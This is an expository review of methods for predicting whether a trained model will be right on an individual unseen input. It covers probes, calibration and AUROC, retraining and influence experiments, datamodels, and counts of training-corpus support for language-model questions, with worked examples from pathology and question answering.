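# Predicting which unseen inputs a trained model will handle correctly

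## What it means to predict success on a single input

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from hand-written rules. Developers usually judge a model by its average score on a test set, a collection of inputs with known answers that they kept out of training. A success predictor is a procedure that estimates how likely the model is to be right on a single input, before anyone knows the true answer. Researchers in medical imaging, chemistry, statistics and language modelling have built success predictors under names such as selective classification and uncertainty estimation.

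Suppose a pathology laboratory has a model that classifies small image patches of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or healthy, and the model scored 95% on its test set. For each new patch, the pathologist has to decide whether to rely on the model's output or examine the tissue by eye. The 95% is not enough to decide this, because the model could be right 95% of the time on every sort of patch, or always right on nine-tenths of patches and right only half the time on the rest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make the same point about language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but that average is not enough to estimate its chance of solving a particular problem, even when the problem is plainly easy or plainly hard.

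With a success predictor, the laboratory could set a threshold on the score and flag every patch below it, so that it would not rely on the model's output for those patches. Estimating average accuracy on a batch of unlabelled inputs is a different and easier task. Jiang and Baek (2022) did this in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* by training a network twice and counting how often the two copies disagreed.

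### Training data, unseen inputs and representations

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, built almost exactly this tissue classifier. They trained an image network on up to 32,000 patches from one Dutch hospital, each labeled by a pathologist. Those patches are the training set, the examples used to adjust the network's internal numbers. Patches from two held-back slides are unseen inputs, but the same hospital prepared and stained them in the same way. A second hospital prepares and stains its slides differently, so its patches are out-of-distribution inputs, and the change of source is a distribution shift. The researchers measured the chance that the network gives a random cancerous patch a higher cancer score than a random healthy one. It was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from the second.

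The shift reduced average accuracy only slightly, but the errors were unevenly distributed. The network turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, its representation, and computes the label from that list. Patches that the network processes similarly have representations that are close together. Among the second hospital's patches, the misclassified ones were typically almost twice as far from their nearest training patches as the correctly classified ones. This kind of distance is one way to measure support, the extent to which the training data justify a model's output on an input.

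An unseen input can still resemble the training data. Pizzochero and Ratti ran 300 proteins that entered a public database in 2026 through ESM-2, a protein model whose training data ended by 2021. Most were still close to proteins from the older data.

### When a prediction can happen

The earliest time to predict success is before the model runs on the input. Someone with the training set can check whether it contains any slides with the new patch's stain, but users of commercial models rarely have that data. An assessor, a separate model trained to predict whether another model will succeed on an input, can also work this early if it reads only the text of a question. It relies on the other model's past record instead of the training data.

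Success can also be predicted later, after the model has read the input but before it begins to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) did this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. They recorded the activations at the last token (word or word piece) of each question, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to get right and wrong, and scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. Trained on trivia questions, the probe also predicted correctness on questions about cities and birth years, but not on school mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that factual and arithmetic correctness correspond to different patterns in the activations. The probe may also fail on mathematics because much of what determines the answer happens in the working, which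 the model has not yet started.

Once the model has answered, a predictor can also use the probability the model gave to its own words, the agreement among several attempts, or the model's stated confidence in its answer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) compares a model's stated confidence about a question before and after it answers. Predicting success beforehand avoids having to produce the output, but it is harder, as *PIE* (2025) points out. The wait hardly matters for a tissue classifier, but an early warning is useful when a language model reasons at length, because the user can send the question to a stronger model instead.

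Long reasoning also makes it harder to separate reading an input from answering it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes predictions from activations 16 to 128 tokens into a response. It uses a filter to catch responses that have already stated an answer by then, so the predictions are meant to come after the model has started working but before it has given an answer to check.

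### A probability over what?

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) equates a model's confidence on an input with the probability that its output is correct. But if the model, the input and the true answer are all fixed, a single output is either right or wrong. For the probability to fall between 0 and 1, something has to vary, and there are at least three candidates for what varies.

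The data of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues includes a question about which country the city of Hungerford is in. The expected answer is the United Kingdom. The figures that follow are invented.

- Ask the same model 100 times, with the usual randomness in how it picks words, and it is right 90 times. The probability is 0.9.
- Train 20 fresh copies, each with a new random seed and a new sample of web pages, and take each copy's most likely answer. Only 8 are right, because few pages mention the town and some samples miss them. The probability is 0.4.
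- Collect many questions about small English towns and put them to the original model. It gets 70% of them right, so the probability is 0.7.

All three numbers are correct, but they serve different purposes. A user about to ask the question once needs the 0.9. The 0.4 is relevant to someone who wants to know whether the training data reliably lead to this answer, and the 0.7 is relevant to an operator responsible for thousands of such questions.

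Success under repeated sampling can be measured in several ways. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four prediction targets: the model's success rate over samples, whether its single most likely response is right, whether a majority vote is right, and whether at least one of K tries is right. Suppose each sample on a question is right with probability 0.4, and every wrong sample gives the same one-word answer. The single most likely response is then wrong, a majority of five samples is right with probability 0.32, and at least one of five is right with probability 0.92. A predictor could be good at one of these targets and poor at another, so its target needs to be stated.

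Retraining hides a choice of its own. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, split the variance of a retrained model's prediction on an input into two terms:

total variance = (variance across seeds, averaged over datasets) + (variance across datasets of the seed-averaged prediction)

The popular shortcut is a deep ensemble, a handful of networks trained on the same data with different seeds, so it estimates only the variation due to the seed. When Jiménez and colleagues retrained networks on 20 resampled datasets with ten seeds each, the spread was wider than a ten-member ensemble had indicated. Retrained models can also all be wrong in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are correct.

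Choosing a class of similar inputs raises an old puzzle in the philosophy of probability, the reference class problem. The new tissue patch belongs to the classes of patches from its hospital, faintly stained patches, and patches on which the model is 97% confident, and the model may have a different error rate on each. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) documents the same problem in medicine, where valid risk models can give one person very different risks. Better data would not necessarily remove the disagreement. According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), data can be used to test a model's average over a large class but never an individual probability, so two models can match the data equally well on many classes and still disagree widely about individuals.

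*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because one can choose a prediction method that guarantees accurate frequencies on the sets one cares about. This is sound advice for the laboratory if it can name those sets in advance. If it cares about patches from the second hospital, it should check the predictor on them, but it cannot do this for a source of patches it has not thought of.

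### Noise and missing knowledge

A model can fail on an input because the input does not determine the answer. For example, two competent pathologists may label the same blurred patch differently, and no amount of training will let a model match both. A model can also fail when the answer is settled but it lacks the knowledge it needs, for instance because no training slide had the same stain. The literature calls uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. More training data can reduce only the epistemic kind. Sampling adds noise on the model's side. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that when a model picks its words at random, whether it answers correctly is also partly random, and no predictor can foresee that part.

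A success predictor has to account for both causes, because both make a correct prediction less likely. A measure of distance from the training data may flag the unfamiliar stain but miss the blurred patch, which can look like hundreds of patches in that data.

Missing knowledge and noise are hard to estimate separately in practice. Jiménez and colleagues drew data from a curve that oscillates quickly with hardly any noise on the left, and runs smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. The members of their ensemble failed to fit the left side and made similar errors there, so the estimate of missing knowledge stayed low while the estimate of noise came out far too high. Each network learns its noise estimate from the gaps between its predictions and the data, and a systematic error produces gaps just as noise does. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty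 Dichotomy*, cites tests of twelve methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

The boundary between noise and missing knowledge can also depend on what the model is allowed to do. There is also a Hungerford in Texas, so a question about Hungerford can be ambiguous. For a chatbot that must answer at once, the doubt about which one the user means is noise, but if it can ask a follow-up question, the same doubt is missing knowledge that the user's reply would supply. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few terms for all the meanings researchers give them. Its most useful point for success prediction is that a model's uncertainty is the loss it would expect if its own beliefs were true, and those beliefs may be wrong. The distinction between noise and missing knowledge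 still helps in deciding what to do about a flagged input, but numerical estimates of the two are much less trustworthy.

### Scoring a success predictor

Suppose a success predictor scores six patches, and a pathologist later establishes which outputs were right.

| Patch | Score | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right |
| B | 0.90 | right |
| C | 0.85 | wrong |
| D | 0.80 | right |
| E | 0.70 | right |
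| F | 0.60 | wrong |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Four successes and two failures make eight pairs. A and B score above C, but D and E do not, so two of those pairs are correctly ordered. All four successes score above F, which adds four more. Six correct pairs out of eight give an AUROC of 0.75. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so a predictor that gave every patch the same score would get 0.5, which is chance level. A perfect ordering gets 1. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe that reads a language model's activations before the model writes any code. The probe ranks a task the model will solve above one it will fail about 88% of the time.

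A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so the model should be right on 80% of the inputs given an 80% chance of success. The six scores average 0.80, but the model was right on four of the six patches, or 67%. This suggests the predictor is overconfident, though six patches are too few to show much. Overconfidence is common. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it, and every model overestimated its success rate.

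Calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. Suppose one predictor gives a score of 0.95 to every patch for the earlier model, which is always right on nine-tenths of patches and at chance on the rest. Another gives 1.0 to the easy patches and 0.5 to the hard ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the constant score has an AUROC of 0.5 and doesn't help the pathologist, while the second predictor reaches 0.97.

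Once the laboratory sets a threshold, coverage is the share of inputs it does not flag, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. With no threshold, the six patches have a selective risk of 33%. A threshold of 0.65 flags only F, leaving 83% coverage and one error in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 also flags E, which was correct, while the confident mistake on C remains, so the risk rises to 25%. At 0.88 only A and B remain, with no errors and 33% coverage. The trade-off can be worthwhile on a realistic scale. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took a network that made about 6.5% errors on small photographs and flagged roughly a fifth of the test images, which brought the error rate on the rest down to 0.9%.

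AUROC does not measure how accurate the underlying model is, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. A poor model with well-ordered scores can have a higher AUROC than an excellent model and still let through many more errors.

A change to a model can improve how well its confidence ranks inputs while making its calibration worse. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared an image model with an average of that model and another, on 917 images of cervical cells. There was no significant difference in accuracy. Averaging made calibration worse, increasing the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points. But the share of images that the system could keep before its first error, starting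 with the most confident, rose from 18.3% to 72.8%. That share depends on the position of the single most confident mistake, so relabelling one image could change it a lot. A steadier measure, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, fell by half, and it fell in all five of the splits tested.

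## Retraining experiments: which inputs a training set lets a model get right

The most direct way to learn how a model's success on an input depends on its training data is to change the data and retrain. Researchers train hundreds or thousands of models on random subsets of one training set, then record which ones get a held-out input right. The share that do is the same kind of probability as the 0.4 for the Hungerford question.

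### Success rates and the amount of training data

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) turned this share into a score in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. For an input x whose correct label is y, they define

C_n(x, y) = E_D [ P( f(x; D) = y ) ]

where D is a random training set of n examples that does not contain x, f(x; D) is the label that a model trained on D gives to x, and E_D is the average over many such sets. The probability P covers the other randomness in training, such as the network's starting weights. Averaging C_n over all inputs gives ordinary test accuracy. Plotting it for one input as n grows gives that input's consistency profile, and the mean of the profile over n is its consistency score.

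CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Measuring all their profiles at every possible n would take more than two trillion models. Jiang and colleagues trained 18,000, one on each of 2,000 subsets at nine sizes from 10% to 90% of the training set. They could use so few sizes because accuracy changes little between nearby ones, and they reused each model to score every image that its subset had left out. At the 90% size, only about 200 of the 2,000 subsets leave out any given image, so the standard error of its success rate can reach 3.5 percentage points. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they trained 2,000 networks at a single size, 70%.

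Models usually classify a typical image correctly even after training on only 10% of the data, because a small sample already contains many images like it. There are also images that most models get wrong even after training on 90% of the data, including some that they get right less often than random guessing would. Many of these hard images look mislabeled, so a low score can mean that the models are right and the label is wrong. Others are ambiguous or show their subject in an odd form, such as a bottle lying on its side.

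On some of the ambiguous images, more data makes the models worse. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" after learning that English past tenses end in "-ed". *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) looks for such reversals by following networks through training and plotting the success rate on a single image against the networks' average accuracy at each stage. Even poor networks succeed on "easy" images, and even the best fail on "hard" ones. The success rate rises with the average on "compatible" images, but on "non-monotone" images it falls over some range while the average rises.

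Kaplun and colleagues then built a test set only from non-monotone images. To exclude wrong labels, they kept only images that a version of CLIP, a large pretrained image model, had classified correctly. They then selected the 100 remaining images with the strongest reversals in each of ten classes. As networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on the 1,000 selected images fell by about 20 percentage points. A decline was to be expected in the network design used to select the images, but a second design showed it too.

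Networks that had first trained on ImageNet improved on the selected images instead. The CLIP filter may have favoured pretrained networks, but pretraining also removed nearly all the reversals on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, which was not filtered. The problem may therefore be smaller for current models, most of which start from extensive pretraining. Still, an operator who replaces a model with one that has higher average accuracy cannot assume that the new model will handle every input the old one did.

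### Inputs that depend on one training example

A consistency profile shows how much data an input needs, but not which data. Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for the particular examples in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They define the influence of training example i on test input j as a difference between two success rates:

infl(i, j) = P(right on j, with i in training) − P(right on j, with i left out)

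A training example's memorization score is its influence on itself. The score is near 1 for a mislabeled image, because a network can reproduce the wrong label only after training on that image, and near 0 for a typical image, because the rest of the data is enough for the network to get it right.

Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. For any pair i and j, they could sort the same models into those that had seen i and those that had not, and compare the two groups' success on j. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet. By their error bound, the standard error of each estimate is at most about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet. They counted an influence as significant only if it was at least 0.15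 and the two images were in the same class. With so many pairs, some will still meet these criteria by chance. When they ran the search twice on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 models each time, about 82% of the pairs from either run appeared in the other.

In CIFAR-100, 888 test images (8.9% of the test set) had a success rate that depended this much on at least one training image, and 774 of them depended this much on only one. In ImageNet, 1,462 test images (2.9%) depended this much on at least one training image, and 1,298 of them on only one. The training image and test image in a pair usually look alike. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below that.

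Feldman and Zhang then removed all the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and trained again. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points, nearly all of it due to those 888. Since 45% is far above chance for 100 classes, other training images must have helped the model classify many of the 888. But a forecaster who knew that the one training image closely resembling a test image had been removed would have good reason to lower the estimated chance that the model gets that test image right.

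Comparing models trained with and without a single example can also miss support for an input. If the input has two close relatives in the training set, removing either one leaves the other, so both appear unimportant. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this by fine-tuning 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some records were unique, while others came in five versions whose answers differed by a word or so. Self-influence, the reduction in loss on a record from including it in training, was 0.50 for records with near-duplicates and 1.41 for unique ones. Yet the models reproduced the answers of records with near-duplicates far more closely, with a text-overlap score of 0.36 against 0.07. A low influence score can therefore mean that an input has either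 no support or plenty.

Meeus and colleagues distinguish unique records from those with near-duplicates by dividing the largest influence on a record by the second largest. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for those with near-duplicates. They also computed the ratio from 1,000 image networks and used it to find natural near-duplicates in CIFAR-10.

### Datamodels

To predict what happens when a whole group of training examples disappears, one needs a model of how their effects add up. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) call this a datamodel in *Datamodels*. They fix one target input and describe each training subset by a mask, a list with a 1 for every training example in the subset and a 0 for every example left out. The datamodel takes the mask and predicts the output on the target of a network trained on that subset:

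predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁m₁ + θ₂m₂ + … + θ_d m_d

Here m_i is the mask entry for training example i, and d is the number of training examples. The margin is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Ilyas and colleagues used the margin instead of recording only whether the answer was correct because the margin also measures how close the decision was.

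In an invented example with three training images, A, B and C, a network's margin on a photograph of an ostrich is −0.4 + 0.8a + 0.3b − 0.3c, where a, b and c are each 1 if the corresponding image is in the training set and 0 if it is not. With all three images, the margin is 0.4 and the network classifies the photograph correctly. Removing only B lowers the margin to 0.1, and the network is still right. Removing only A lowers it to −0.4, and the network is wrong.

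The weights come from a linear regression in which every data point is a trained network. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. Each took 17 seconds, and a machine with eight graphics processors could train about 40,000 a day. They recorded every network's margin on every image, so they could use the same networks for all the regressions. Few training images should matter for any one target, so the regression also penalises the total size of the weights (a method known as LASSO), which sets most of them to zero. Without this penalty, 300,000 networks gave worse predictions than 10,000 did with it.

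On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true ones. Each "true" margin was an average over 100 networks trained on the same subset, so the result describes typical behaviour, and single runs still vary around it. In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images chosen for their relevance to the target. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images. This is strong evidence that a simple sum describes much of the effect of retraining, even for subsets unlike those in the regression.

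Datamodels can also estimate how few training images a correct prediction depends on. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify it on average. Removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. They retrained networks without the chosen images and confirmed the error in over 90% of cases. They also tried other ways of choosing which images to remove, including distance in a pretrained network's representation, but the best of these needed over 600 images where the datamodel needed 40.

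When a test image has a small support set, a slightly different training set could have produced a different answer. This is useful to know before retraining on new data or relying on the model for a rarely photographed subject. Networks trained on the full data still get most of these images right.

### What carries over to a new input

The pathologist with a new tissue patch cannot compute any of these scores as defined, because each compares the model's output with the correct label. A datamodel also covers only one target, so a new patch needs a new regression, which requires running every network in the pool on the patch. Someone who had kept the pool could more easily count how many networks agree on a label, which doesn't require knowing the correct one. Agreement is least reliable on images where training on more data makes networks more likely to choose the same wrong label.

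*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) proposes a measure that requires only one trained network and its training set. A deep network processes an image in a series of layers, each with its own representation. At each layer, the method finds the 30 training images whose representations are closest to the new image's and takes their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label always matches the network's final output. If the labels at layers 0 to 5 are plane, bird, plane, bird, bird, bird, and the network answers "bird", the depth is 3.

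Depth helped predict results on unseen images. Baldock and colleagues trained 25 networks on each of four image collections and found that an image's depth in one network predicted how strongly the other 24 would agree on it. In a separate experiment, they trained 250 networks per collection, each with a random tenth of the images held back, and outputs that settled in early layers were more often correct. Depths also correlated across random seeds and network designs. These results are trends across groups of images with the same depth, so they are weaker evidence of how well depth would rank one image against another.

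Depth is a misleading guide for images that resemble the wrong class. Birds in flight against a blue sky resemble aeroplanes, so the votes settle early and the answer is nearly always wrong. Baldock and colleagues could identify such images because their depth was small when they were left out of training but large when they were included with their true label. For a new input, only the first depth is available, so the flying bird looks like an easy case. The experiments used small images and fairly small networks. Baldock and colleagues expected the pattern to hold for larger models and other tasks, but left testing this to later work.

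Learning speed can also stand in for the consistency score, and it takes much less computation to measure. Jiang and colleagues recorded the probability that a network gave to an image's correct label, averaged over the course of training. The rank correlation between this average and the consistency score reached about 0.9, so one training run recovers most of a ranking that had taken thousands of runs. Distances between raw pixels barely predicted the score, with correlations no higher than about 0.15. Distances in the network's learned representation did better, especially when they took labels into account.

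Later work supports using learning speed as a substitute for memorization scores. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) computed true leave-one-out memorization scores for 150 CIFAR-100 images. Feldman and Zhang's estimates closely tracked these scores, and the training step after which the network always got an image right closely tracked the estimates. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes an even simpler measure, an example's average loss over all training epochs. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), lists other substitutes based on influence functions and the shape of the loss.

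However, these results concern images whose labels the network was training on. They show that one can rate the difficulty of training images with little compute, but not that one can predict success on unseen inputs. Jiang and colleagues also tried averages that ignore the label, such as the network's highest probability for any class. These did only slightly worse, but the network had still trained on those images' labels. Baldock and colleagues came closer to predicting success on unseen inputs by studying held-out images. For each image, they recorded the training step after which the network's output stopped changing, whether or not it was correct. Images whose outputs settled early tended to have a small prediction depth, which goes with higher accuracy. A developer who saves copies of a model during training could compute this step for any new input, though the evidence that it predicts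 success is indirect.

Feldman and Zhang tried to speed up the experiment by training a network once on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its representations, and retraining only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 strongly memorized training images, compared with 18,099. The network had already learned its representations from the images that the experiment was supposed to leave out. Any score that holds the final representation fixed may therefore understate how much an output depends on a few training examples.

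### Language models

Retraining a language model thousands of times from scratch is feasible only for small models, but the definition of memorization carries over easily to language models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it as counterfactual memorization, which is the average performance on a passage among models trained on it, minus the average among models that were not.

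Two recent papers try to estimate this difference with fewer models. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the models that were not trained on a passage with one model's loss on unseen strings of similar frequency. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models are enough for an estimate that is correct on average, if a random split decides which of them trains on the passage. The estimate from a single pair is noisy. The noise averages out over thousands of passages, but a forecaster usually needs an estimate for one particular passage.

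In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens. The copies came in eight groups of four. Within each group, the copies were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for three of them. One copy received a passage about a real musician, another a matching passage about an invented person, and the third random characters. The fourth kept the original row.

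Fifty steps later, copies that had read one of the two fluent passages still predicted that passage better than copies that had read the other, by about 0.04 nats, or roughly 4% more probability per token. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. For the invented person, the experiment could have detected an effect about two-thirds the size of the original, so most of the advantage probably faded. For the real musician, it could not have detected even the full original effect, so that result shows little about whether the advantage faded. The copies also read the passage very early in training, and text that a model reads late may leave a stronger trace.

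The earlier image networks were trained on the same data many times, whereas these language models were trained on theirs only once. After a single pass, one relevant sentence in the training text may be weak evidence that the model can use it. Repetition has a clearer effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) measured it in *Train Once, Answer All* by running ten experiments inside a single training run, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters trained on up to 210 billion tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, inserting benchmark questions with their answers four times raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and inserting them 144 times raised it by 19 points.

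Running experiments together saves compute, but one experiment could affect another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for such interactions beforehand by continuing to train an existing model, and found them negligible. The ten experiments together altered only 1.8% of the training text.

Two of their other results show why looking for an exact copy of an input is not enough. The model completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences word for word, although those exact sequences never appeared in its training text. In another experiment, they replaced 0.09% of the training text with synthetic school mathematics problems. The model improved on new problems of the same kind, and slightly on problems that took more steps than any it had trained on.

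Each of these models was trained only once, so every question has a single outcome. That is enough to estimate how much repetition helps a group of questions on average. But estimating how often retrained models would answer one particular question correctly still takes many training runs, or an approximation such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example without retraining.

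## Counting how often the training text covers a question

Someone who has a language model's training text can measure support for a question by counting relevant documents, without retraining the model. For a question about Hungerford, they could count the documents that mention Hungerford, or those that mention both Hungerford and the United Kingdom. They would expect the model to do better on questions with higher counts.

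Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that models did better on numerical reasoning problems whose numbers were common in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention the entities (named things such as people, towns or films) in a question and its answer. They found that models often fail on facts with few such documents. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for these counts and proposed looking facts up only when their subject is unpopular. They also built PopQA, a question set used in several later tests.

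### From a corpus to a count

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, applied the whole procedure to nanochat, a family of small language models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both have answer keys.

1. Build a searchable index of the corpus.
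2. For each question, retrieve the 100 documents that best match its words.
3. Look for the answer from the key in those documents, ignoring capitals and extra spaces.
4. Have another language model read the 256 words on either side of each match and decide whether the passage answers the question.
5. Count the documents that pass.

The predicted chance that the model answers a new question correctly is its measured accuracy on questions with similar counts. The count covers only the 100 documents that the retrieval step ranks highest, so it cannot exceed 100 and misses any relevant document ranked lower.

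Other tools count exact phrases across the whole corpus. Infini-gram uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find the first and last by binary search and compute the count from their positions. A query over 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 20 milliseconds. A related tool, OLMoTrace, finds passages in a model's output that appear word for word in its training documents.

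### Accidental matches and missed mentions

Many string matches are accidental. One of the Natural Questions asks who won last year's NCAA women's basketball, and the listed answer is South Carolina. The search matched a document that mentions South Carolina only for beating another team in October. Gu and colleagues found the answer string for 73.9% of the Natural Questions, but only 66.2% still had a supporting document after the language model's check. On SQuAD the share fell from 78.9% to 70.9%.

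String searches also miss relevant text. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. An article may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for the full name finds none of these. Adding "Buffalo" to the search also returns text about the city and the animal.

Gottesman and colleagues instead labelled the mentions of entities throughout English Wikipedia, using its hyperlinks, a program that links names to entities, and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. They compared, for 1,000 entities, searching these labels with several kinds of string search. Searching the labels found more relevant passages than string search did for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the kind of string search, and over 97% of the passages it returned were relevant. In the longest lists of results,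 84% of the passages were relevant for an exact search on the main name, and 27% for a search that added other names and ignored capitals.

Labelling the 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight graphics processors. OLMo 2, a larger family of open models, was pretrained on more than a thousand times as much text, so most studies of large corpora still rely on string matching.

Long phrases are often missing even from very large corpora. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) split questions into short runs of tokens and searched for each run in RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. For one version of Natural Questions, 21% of the four-token runs and 44% of the five-token runs never occurred. Many of the missing runs were ordinary English, such as "asked king to send him". A zero count for a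 long phrase is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to answer the question.

Even an accurate count of how often an entity is mentioned leaves out the effect of the name used in the question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym Jack Back. For ten models with public training text, they counted how often the entity appeared under any of its names and how often the particular name in the question appeared. With the name count held fixed, the entity count had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.15 with accuracy. The two counts overlap heavily, which lowers this figure, but much of the variation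 in accuracy clearly has other causes.

### How accuracy rises with the count

Gu and colleagues sorted the questions into four bands by number of supporting documents, from 1–5 to 51 or more. In the two larger sizes of nanochat, accuracy more than doubled from the lowest band to the highest. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly, so there were almost no correct answers to predict from the counts.

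The gap between questions with and without a supporting document was even larger. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the Natural Questions that had a supporting document and 0.8% of those that did not. On SQuAD the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. The gap may be exaggerated because the search and the scoring use the same answer key. If the wording in the key is unusual, the search finds no document and the scoring marks a correct response wrong.

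The choice of what to count also matters. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters on their labelled Wikipedia text and tested them on PopQA. Accuracy followed the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than it followed page views or the number that mention either one alone. The models answered 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together. Larger models did better on these frequent facts but hardly any better on rare ones. Still, the largest model forgot some very frequent facts during training and learned some rare ones.

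Two facts with the same co-occurrence count may still differ in difficulty. According to *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025), a model recalls the location of NVIDIA's headquarters more easily than Apple's, because "Apple" appears in so many unrelated contexts. The paper therefore scores a fact with subject s and object o by

I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log [ P(s, o) / ( P(s) P(o) ) ]

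where P(s, o) is the share of paragraphs that mention both, and P(s) and P(o) are the shares that mention each one. Suppose, in a corpus of a million paragraphs, that two companies each appear with their home city in 100 paragraphs, and that each city appears in 1,000. One company's name appears in 10,000 paragraphs and the other's in 200. The two pairs then occur together 10 times and 500 times as often as they would by chance, and the second fact's score is 2.7 times the first's.

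The researchers tested 12,468 facts on four models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, three of which they had trained. Co-occurrence counts explained 68% to 75% of the variance in accuracy, and the new score explained 78% to 84%. Adjusting the score for model size raised this to 84% to 86%. These percentages probably describe averages over groups of facts, not success on single questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the adjusted score's reported error and percentage together imply that accuracy has a variance of about 0.39, but the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25.

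In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), Kim, Chung and colleagues trained models from scratch on four corpora and found that accuracy on a benchmark was higher when the corpus's word frequencies were closer to the benchmark's. Comparing word frequencies can help a developer choose a corpus, but it gives every question in a benchmark the same score, so it can't predict which ones a model will answer correctly.

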